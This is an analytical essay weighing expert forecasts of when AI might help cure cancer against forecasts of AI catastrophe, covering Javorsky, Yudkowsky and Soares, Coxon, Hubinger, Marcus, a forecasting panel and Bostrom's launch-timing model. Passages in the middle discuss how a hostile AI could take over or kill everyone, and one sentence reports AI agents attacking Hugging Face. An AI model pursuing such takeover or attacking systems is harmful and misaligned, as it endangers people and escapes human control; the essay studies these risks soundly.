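Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for caution about advanced AI. In March 2026 the institute released an audio version of her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* as *AI vs Cancer*. AI companies often say that superintelligence will cure cancer, which makes anyone who wants to slow AI development seem willing to let patients die. Javorsky replies that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds cures back.

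In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology, she said that the doubling time of medical knowledge was 50 years in the 1950s and is now 73 days by some estimates, yet the number of treatments approved has stayed flat. The world also has more scientists than laboratory benches. These figures suggest that more research doesn't automatically produce more drugs. They are weaker evidence about an AI more capable than any scientist, because Amodei's forecast relies on a few exceptional discoveries a year, not on the volume of research.

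The other bottlenecks she describes are harder to dismiss. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because scientists had spent decades adding sequences and structures to a shared database. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable, and the United States doesn't even pool the genetic data and scans that its hospitals already collect. An AI also can't work out a treatment from basic rules, as it can a mathematical proof. Javorsky said that computers covering the whole Earth couldn't simulate a minute of one person's biology. Researchers therefore have to run tests on living things, and more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people.

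Most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years, and AI can't create more patients to enrol. Even after a successful trial, a company may drop the treatment. For example, doctors use a new antibiotic sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which can leave too little revenue to justify seeking approval.

Amodei had pointed to the Covid vaccines as evidence that trials can go quickly. Javorsky thinks Covid is a poor guide to cancer. People showed symptoms 7 to 10 days after exposure, so the trials produced results quickly, and scientists had already worked on the vaccine technology for more than a decade.

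She wants developers to build narrow AI for particular medical tasks, using carefully chosen data. Such systems already help spot breast cancer on scans, predict whether a new drug will be toxic and check during surgery whether any tumour remains. She would also fund more projects like the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for over 20 years, and use AI to make expensive treatments such as CAR-T cheaper to manufacture. CAR-T uses a patient's own immune cells and costs upwards of $400,000.

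Javorsky contrasts the $540 billion or more going into superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion a year that the US National Cancer Institute spends. But investors who gave up on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily put their money into cancer research.

She is less gloomy than Colin about the benefits, and thinks better tools, new biology and better incentives could bring a lot of progress against cancer in the next decade. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that he expected AI and big data to make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone wouldn't solve it. The US energy secretary had suggested that most cancers could become manageable conditions in five to eight years. All of them could be right, because a dent, a manageable condition and a cure are different outcomes. Javorsky points out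 that even experts find "cancer" and "cure" hard to define.

### Strong enough to end humanity, too weak to cure cancer?

The institute takes the power of superintelligence seriously. Marcus reports in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "the most important book of the decade". That book, published in 2025, is about how superintelligence would kill everyone. Tegmark also discussed losing control of AI on the institute's podcast in November 2026.

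Tegmark's praise for the book doesn't commit him, let alone Javorsky, to every claim in it. Neither his praise nor her argument about cancer depends on superintelligence arriving in a particular year, so the two don't conflict over dates. But they may conflict over how powerful AI would be, because if slow experiments, scarce data and physical work would hold back an AI looking for cures, they might also hold back one trying to take over.

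| Bottleneck | Cures | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Years of watching patients | Seconds for a cyberattack, perhaps years for a new disease |
| Scarce data | Few good records of how cancers develop | Plenty of software to study, but no better data on the human body |
| Physical work | Laboratories, factories and hospitals | Little for a cyberattack, a great deal for replacing human workers |
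| Volunteers for trials | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Profit and official approval | Essential | Unnecessary |

The answer depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI can test an attack on a copy of the target's software and get a result almost immediately. Someone designing a new disease would face several of Javorsky's problems, since they couldn't simulate a human body either, and results in mice might mislead them. An AI would need power stations, chip factories and robots to run them before it could operate without people. If it killed everyone before it had those, it would soon lose its electricity.

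Colin can reasonably reply that a catastrophe doesn't have to go through hospitals or regulators, and that destroying is easier than curing. A poison doesn't have to spare healthy cells, but a cancer drug does, and those cells closely resemble the tumour cells it has to kill. An attacker whose first attempt fails can also switch targets, but a researcher who fails to cure pancreatic cancer can't help those patients by curing something else.

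This reply works better for a disaster that kills many people than for one that kills everyone. Extinction would require an AI to reach people in remote places and overcome those who fought back. According to Lawfare's review of the book Tegmark praised, the book doesn't settle whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Colin also has to assume the same AI capabilities when he estimates the risks and the benefits. If he thinks a superintelligence could get around the need for physical work by quickly building robots or persuading people to help it, he should accept that it could also equip laboratories, run thousands of experiments at once and collect much of the missing data. It would still have to wait to see whether patients stayed well, but many of Javorsky's other bottlenecks would shrink.

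Her point about data could still explain part of his gap. Colin got 13 years by assuming that the cures needed two more years of AI progress than the catastrophe, followed by a lag of 12 years rather than one. If researchers first needed five years to collect better data, he could explain 2 + (17 − 1) = 18 of his 30 years. If the catastrophe also took five years to build, instead of one, that would fall to 14. With a one-year lag for the catastrophe, explaining all 30 would require 17 years of data collection before development of the cures could start. That figure isn't absurd, since the UK Biobank has taken longer, but researchers have been using its data along the way and are unlikely to need 17 more years of it for every cancer.

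### Yudkowsky and Soares: safety first, then cures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagree with Javorsky about what superintelligence could do for medicine. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they accept that superintelligence could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built it.

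They object that people don't know how to give such a system goals that match people's own. The book's main claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies. Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, would add "probably" but otherwise agrees. On this view, hurrying doesn't bring the cures sooner, because the superintelligence would kill everyone, including the patients.

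*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, declines to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. It says that might take another ten years, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. It compares this uncertainty to that of Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have known that the first would be ready in six years. It also cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose expected date for general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that.

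Yudkowsky and Soares aren't using timelines selectively, because the same superintelligence would bring both the cures and the catastrophe. If a superintelligence made with current methods has a chance *q* of killing everyone, the chance that its cures help anyone for long is at most 1 − *q*. They think *q* is close to 1, so they expect almost no benefit from it whether it arrives in 2028 or 2058. Their argument doesn't depend on a gap between dates, unlike Ruth's case for going ahead, which fails if her two dates turn out to be close together.

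They also reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. They would have people learn to build it safely first and get the cures afterwards. In the meantime, they would speed up ordinary medical research with narrow AI, as Javorsky would. They don't say how long it would take to build superintelligence safely, which matters a great deal to someone already ill. They suggest that people who can't wait have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them, but nobody knows whether revival will ever be possible.

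The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies another weak point in this reasoning, the unstated premise that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to pursue long-term goals. If a company could build one that only answered questions honestly, doctors might get many of the cures without the same danger. The cures and the danger would then require different abilities and could arrive at different times.

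Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date, so they cannot be wrong about one. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Recent surprises in AI justify wide uncertainty, but Yudkowsky and Soares could express it by giving probabilities for several dates, which would be more useful to a planner.

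### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

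Coxon was describing what his colleagues thought possible, and he gave no probability. He gave other dates in interviews. Hopkins (2026) writes in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. According to a post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, Coxon warned on Fox News that AI could become able to take over the world by the end of the decade if nobody slowed its development. The dates are compatible, because people could lose control of an AI before it was able to take over. But each is a date by which something *could* happen, which may be much earlier than it is likely to happen, and the Fox date also assumes that nobody slows development.

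In a reply to Coxon, Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure its goals match people's. His decade ends in September 2036, almost six years after Coxon's. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Neither man forecast "a 10% chance by 2030", which would combine one's probability with the other's date.

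In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Nolan compared Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control. Hubinger's number is limited to ten years and the survey figures are not, so Hubinger's is more alarming than the similar percentages suggest.

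Hubinger's post didn't explain how he arrived at 10%. Josh Marshall argued in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that AI researchers assign probabilities to events they have no framework for estimating. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable", according to Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton's support shows that Hubinger isn't the only one who finds 10% plausible, but it doesn't explain where the number came from.

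Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "revolutionize any field overnight". If "any field" includes medicine, he expects AI to be able to find cures at about the same time as it becomes able to cause a catastrophe. That is the opposite of Colin's view, though it ignores the years that trials take. Coxon didn't say when patients would benefit, and Hubinger's post didn't mention benefits. A warning about extinction doesn't have to cover medicine, so their silence isn't evidence that they expect cures late. But anyone weighing benefits against risks will need another source for when the benefits would arrive.

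### Marcus: harms now, extinction not by 2030

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of AI companies, responded within hours. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (2026), he called Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disturbing, but disagreed "around timing" and wanted more about current harms. A day later he published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), addressed to a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon.

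Marcus made two objections. The first was that AI wasn't yet superintelligent or trying to take over, and wouldn't be trying anytime soon. This objection is easier to challenge, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and Lifland and colleagues later gave sizeable odds to AI as good as top experts by the end of 2027. His second objection, which faster AI progress doesn't resolve, was that even a hostile superintelligence would need a way to kill every last person, and he had never seen a convincing explanation of how it could.

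In his headline, he rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, but we can't infer from it what he would say about Hubinger's date of 2036. He expects superintelligence eventually, so his calm about 2030 doesn't extend to every later year.

Marcus does worry about other dangers. In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). This is consistent with his view of extinction, since even a medical chatbot's bad advice could kill someone.

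Marcus dates the benefits in the same way. In *F Cancer*, he agrees with Javorsky that bad incentives hold back cures, but thinks she underestimates how much the algorithms need to improve. He expects AI to help soon with paperwork and finding patients for trials, and later with more dramatic discoveries. In The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), he called fears of extinction "overblown" and said that AI "not yet invented" might help medicine. He therefore expects modest benefits and real harms from today's AI, and puts both the great cures and the great dangers further off.

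| | Dangers | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Javorsky | No year | A lot of progress against cancer possible within a decade, without superintelligence |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Perhaps ten years, perhaps tomorrow | Cures from superintelligence once people can build it safely, no year |
| Coxon | Extinction possible by the end of the decade | AI able to transform any field "soon", no date for cures |
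| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 | None mentioned |
| Marcus | Deaths and other harms now, extinction not by 2030 | Better tools soon, dramatic cures later |

### Reasons to want the danger to be near

A danger expected by 2030 gets more attention than one expected by 2070 and makes action seem more urgent. Marcus says the people he calls doomers are very good at winning publicity and may have raised close to a billion dollars. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* describes a temptation among safety advocates to embrace Yudkowsky and Soares's book because anything that draws attention to AI risk seems useful. An advocate who gave in to that temptation might repeat an early date without fully believing it.

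Coxon's finances do not clearly support the idea that greed motivated his warning. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, though according to Axios he still had a stake in OpenAI. That stake would lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, but it might gain value if Marcus is right that investors put in billions more each time someone says AI could kill everyone.

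There is some evidence for that effect. Transformer's *Book Review* describes how Yudkowsky's influence led Peter Thiel to invest in DeepMind, which helped start the race Yudkowsky had warned against. But Yudkowsky clearly didn't want that result, so it isn't evidence of why he gave the warnings.

Personal experience can also affect what people expect. Javorsky and Amodei both lost their fathers to illness. A cure for his father's disease soon followed. Her father died over a decade ago, and when she looked up how much progress oncologists had made since then, she found that survival had barely changed. She is much more sceptical of promised cures than Amodei is.

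Campaigners for a slowdown gain if the danger from AI seems near and the cures seem far off, or seem not to need superintelligence, because the hope of cures is one of the main arguments for hurrying. AI companies gain if both seem near. The Future of Life Institute's *New AI vs Cancer essay meme contest* offered $100 gift cards for memes that spread the ideas in Javorsky's essay. These incentives are a reason to check the bottlenecks she describes carefully. Several of them hold up well, since hospitals and drug companies record how long trials take and how often treatments fail. Her institute has given much less evidence about how far the same obstacles would slow a hostile AI.

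## One expert panel's forecasts of both benefits and risks

Coxon and Hubinger gave dates for the danger from AI but not for the cures, and Javorsky did the reverse. A fairer comparison needs both forecasts from the same people. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, asked one panel to forecast AI's risks and, a few weeks later, its benefits.

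### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Its authors include Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It sends out a new survey, or "wave", every month and plans to continue for three years.

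Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and on many questions they give several percentiles. In 2025, for example, they forecast the share of American work hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The median expert's 50th percentile was 18% and 25th percentile was 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. These percentiles are more useful to a planner than the broad periods in Etzioni's 2016 survey.

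Many questions are about what would happen in a particular scenario for AI progress. In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave the same scenarios to economists and others. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by the end of 2030. It can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A moderate scenario is between the two. All three describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

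### Why it helps to fix the scenario

Ruth may be picturing a brilliant scientist when she predicts cures and a chatbot when she dismisses the danger. But a panellist who answers both questions for the rapid scenario has to assume much the same AI for both. The difference in capability dates in the earlier formula is therefore small, and most of any gap has to come from the lags.

That removes only one source of selective use of timelines. A panellist can still expect hospitals to adopt AI slowly and attackers to adopt it quickly, with or without good reason. The scenarios also stop at the end of 2030, so panellists had to decide for themselves how AI improves after that. The full description of rapid progress mentions custom cancer cures but not weapons, hacking or loss of control, so panellists had to work out the dangers on their own.

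Surveys that cover only benefits or only risks can't show how experts' expectations for the two compare. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Their answers show how worried they were, but not whether or when they expected great benefits.

### What the panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

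The experts also estimated when such an event would happen if one occurred, giving a 25% chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. If these estimates assume an event before the end of 2050, multiplying them by the 62% chance of one gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A reader who remembered only "50% by 2035" would think the experts expect the danger much sooner than they do.

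The panel also made forecasts about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Wave 10, on benefits, ran from 16 June to 7 July, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The table gives the median expert's forecasts from both waves.

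| Date | Outcome | No scenario | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2031 | AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | About 16% | | |
| 2031 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| By 2035 | AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | About 31% | | |
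| By 2050 | AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | 62% | | |
| By 2050 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | | 1% | 5% |
| 2050 | Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (2.5 million in 2023) | | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| 2050 | Yearly growth in advanced economies (recently about 2%) | | | 5% |
| By 2100 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | | 2% | 10% |
| 2100 | US life expectancy (now 79) | | 85 | 95 |

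In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress raises both the benefits and the risks. It makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely for 2030 and five times as likely for the later dates. It also prevents more than a million deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050 and adds ten years to American lives by 2100. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it gives governments and society less time to adapt.

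Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance by 2100, which is too high to support Ruth's view, and a 1% chance by 2030, which is far too low to support Colin's. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% by 2036 is also far above the panel's forecasts, although it concerns human extinction, a much more extreme event.

The panel is cautious about medicine too. It forecasts that life expectancy will rise from 79 in 2023 to 95 in 2100, a gain of about two and a half months per year. Kurzweil's escape velocity requires a gain of 12 months per year, though his claim covers only people who look after themselves.

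The experts expect both more benefit and more harm from AI than the public does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in a spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts also thought a major harmful event was much more likely than the public did, so their optimism as a group doesn't seem to come from ignoring the dangers.

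### Does the panel expect the harms first?

The table shows the dangers in 2030 and the medical benefits only in 2050, partly because of the dates the researchers chose. They asked the panel when a harmful event would happen, but for disease and life expectancy they picked the years and asked for the numbers. A forecast of 500,000 deaths in 2050 doesn't show when deaths would start to fall faster.

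As a rough illustration, suppose that deaths from the three diseases follow the slow path until 2030, then fall by the same percentage every year until they reach 500,000 in 2050. In 2035 about 1.5 million people would die of them, compared with 2.1 million on the slow path. Rapid progress would be saving more than 500,000 lives a year by the middle date for the harmful event. But if most of the improvement came in the 2040s, which is equally consistent with the panel's forecasts for 2050, it would be saving hardly any lives by that date.

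The size of each effect also matters. An event that kills 50 people is small next to a million fewer deaths a year, so it would naturally come sooner. A benefit worth $100 billion may already have arrived. In Wave 10, the median expert estimated that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, to give up AI in 2026. At that rate, 19 million users get more than $100 billion of value a year, and far more Americans than that use AI. The comparison is loose, because a few heavy users pull up the average and the harm has to come from a single event, but it still puts a large benefit several years before the harm.

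The choice of diseases also makes the benefits seem further off. Doctors can already treat all three, and many forecasters wrote that people still die of them because of poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI would help mainly by reducing poverty. The question measures how fast treatment reaches poor countries more than how fast AI can find new cures, so it is a poor test of Amodei's forecast for cancer or Alzheimer's.

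Some of the harms probably will come before the medical gains. A cyberattack doesn't require a country to build clinics first, and many of the harms the panel considers most likely don't require AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes. But nobody can work out how many years separate the harms from the medical gains when only the harms have dates.

### Economic gains and losses at the same dates

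Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about economic gains and losses at the same two dates, 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

The median economist expected American growth of 3.3% a year up to 2030 with rapid progress, compared with 2.0% with slow progress. The same economists expected rapid progress to lower the share of adults working or looking for work, from 61.5% to 59.3% in 2030. They expected both effects to be larger by 2050, with growth 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow progress and the share in the workforce 4.2 points lower, which Karger and colleagues equate to roughly 10 million lost jobs. A smaller workforce isn't always a harm, since people may stop working because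 they can afford to. But when forecasts for the same year are compared, the gains don't come noticeably later than the losses.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists didn't expect growth to exceed anything in American history. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. The people working in AI were more optimistic, and their median forecast was 5.3% growth by 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

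### Which scenario is more likely?

The forecasts for each scenario don't show how likely the scenario is. On that question, the institute's survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when 2030 came. The first version of its 2025 paper misreported the average answer, 23%, as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the difference.

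The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, they expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 15% to. Their best forecast of the percentage is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5, more than twice the chance they give to rapid progress. Some people probably misread the question as well, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability.

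This mistake doesn't affect the forecasts in the table, which assume a scenario. It matters if someone combines the columns into one overall forecast. The economists in Karger's survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the institute's panellists gave it a higher chance in February 2026.

Those chances may be too low. In the spring survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts also gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050 if it happened at all, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The much nearer dates in Lifland and colleagues' autumn forecast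 suggest giving the rapid column more weight than the panel did, at least for effects that don't depend on robots.

### What the medians hide

A panel can look balanced even if most of its members are not. The table below shows two invented groups of three people. Each person forecasts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 and deaths from the three diseases in 2050, assuming rapid progress for both forecasts.

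| | Group A: catastrophe | Group A: deaths | Group B: catastrophe | Group B: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 million |
| Person 2 | 5% | 500,000 | 5% | 500,000 |
| Person 3 | 30% | 1.5 million | 30% | 100,000 |
| Median | 5% | 500,000 | 5% | 500,000 |

Both groups have the same medians as the real panel. In Group A, Person 1 resembles Ruth, who expects large benefits and almost no danger, and Person 3 resembles Colin. Alhakami and Slovic found this pattern in people's judgments of other technologies. In Group B, Person 1 thinks AI won't change much and Person 3 thinks it will change a great deal, for better or worse. They disagree about how powerful AI's effects will be, and neither is selective.

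The institute has made one comparison between forecasts by the same person, but both forecasts were of risks. It divided each panellist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI by their estimate of the risk from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's answers were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of the three scenarios added up to 100%, and asked people to reconsider answers that failed. They also found that economists who thought rapid progress more likely tended to forecast slightly higher growth and a smaller workforce than other economists did. That looks a little like Group B, although the two sets of forecasts overlapped a great deal.

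Differences over what AI would do within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, compared with only 0.3% for differences over which scenario was coming. The rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. If the same is true of forecasts about medicine and catastrophe, giving everyone the same scenario leaves most of their disagreement in place. Some of that disagreement may arise because people imagine different versions of the scenario. Those who departed from the description of rapid progress usually assumed faster gains in mental work and slower gains in robotics. A panellist could also have imagined one version when answering about risks in May and another when answering about benefits in July.

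None of these comparisons pairs a person's forecast of benefits with that person's forecast of catastrophe. The institute could do this for everyone who took part in both waves. It has already matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters from two earlier waves to see how their views of AI's impact had changed.

The most useful comparison would be of how far each panellist's two forecasts move between the slow and rapid scenarios. Suppose a panellist lowers their forecast of deaths in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000 because AI is much more capable, but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%. That panellist thinks greater capability increases the benefits but not the danger. They may have a good reason, such as LeCun's view that machines won't want power unless someone builds in the desire, and their written explanation would show whether they gave one. If many panellists made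 this kind of forecast without explaining it, that would be much better evidence of selective reasoning than any group median.

The institute would need a new survey to compare dates. It could ask each panellist to assume the rapid scenario and give the years by which a benefit and a harm of similar size would each have a 10% and a 50% chance of happening. Half the panel should answer the questions about benefits first, because in 2026 everyone answered the questions about risks first.

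## Bostrom's model: how the assumed dates change the decision

Whether and when to build superintelligence depends both on forecasts of AI's benefits and risks and on how much risk the benefits are worth. In February 2026 Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book prompted many of the early warnings, published a mathematical model of this choice. Changing the dates in the model shows in which cases a selective timeline would lead to a different decision.

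In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence with the right goals might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, but one with the wrong goals might kill everybody.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of future generations, which Bostrom stressed in earlier work. It also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether AI systems deserve moral concern. He doesn't draw policy recommendations from the model, and when he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

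### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it, a choice that Yudkowsky and Soares reject because they want people to learn to build it safely first. It uses three quantities:

- *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone.
- 40 years is the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence. It is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30.
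- 1,400 years is the life expectancy after a successful launch. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that chance forever would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, more years on average.

Launching therefore gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and it beats never launching when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

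*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The break-even risk is 97% because success would make the average remaining life 35 times as long, which means a one-in-35 chance of success is enough to break even. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% depends on assuming that superintelligence would almost end ageing, and it isn't an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

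### How long to wait

In Bostrom's fuller models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, but some of them die before the launch. He sets the death rate at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research prevents more expected loss than the year's ordinary deaths cause. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

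Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007) and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall to that level. After that, another year of research would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, but deaths from ordinary causes would cancel the gain.

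Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because AI soon becomes safe enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting would add too little safety to justify the delay.

Bostrom then discounts future years of life at 3% a year, so they count for less the further off they are. He also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life now, and that extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer, since ten more years matter more to someone who has 30 left than to someone who has 1,390. The table shows the best wait before launch when research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

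| Model | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with extra years losing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom bases his main advice on a model that separates the time before AGI exists from the time between its arrival and its full deployment. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. In one version, AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause after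 AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom's slogan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. If people could also speed up development in the 20% case, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years entirely and pause for 1.3 years. That conclusion depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no data. It also requires whoever has the AGI to stop. Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead, and that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or turn into a permanent ban. Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days are a little shorter than the 3.6-month pause, and they don't restrict deployment.

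### The dates inside the model

In Bostrom's equations, the death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07% on the day of a successful launch, so the cures take effect immediately. But he thinks AI just short of AGI probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Even a superintelligence would face some of these delays. Bostrom does say that a single launch date simplifies a more gradual process.

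In the model, the catastrophe has no lag either. It happens at launch or never, and the risk falls only while people wait to launch. The same system brings both the cures and the danger, so their capability dates are also the same. Bostrom's timeline is therefore not selective, though it is very fast for both benefits and risks.

The assumed death rate is a bigger problem for the short waits. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it treats a child and a 90-year-old as equally likely to die next year. With 0.75% in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, not 18.6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would mean waiting years instead of eight months, though the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.

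### Moving the cures and the danger

The example below keeps Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% and compares never launching with launching today at a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the launch succeeds, 882 of every 1,000 people live to see the cures if they arrive five years later, and 368 do if they take 40 years.

In this model, everyone who is alive when the cures arrive gains 1,360 years of life expectancy (1,400 − 40). The expected years of life per person are therefore:

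Cures after 5 years: 0.8 × (40 + 0.882 × 1,360) = 992

Cures after 40 years: 0.8 × (40 + 0.368 × 1,360) = 432

With the later date, 514 more people in every 1,000 die, but launching still gives people far more years of life on average than the 40 they would get without it.

Now suppose the catastrophe, if it comes, happens 40 years after launch. People then get up to 40 more years even if the launch eventually kills everyone. The table shows expected years per person for each combination of dates. The middle column applies a 3% discount rate to future years, and the last shows the results if the cures raise life expectancy only to 60 years.

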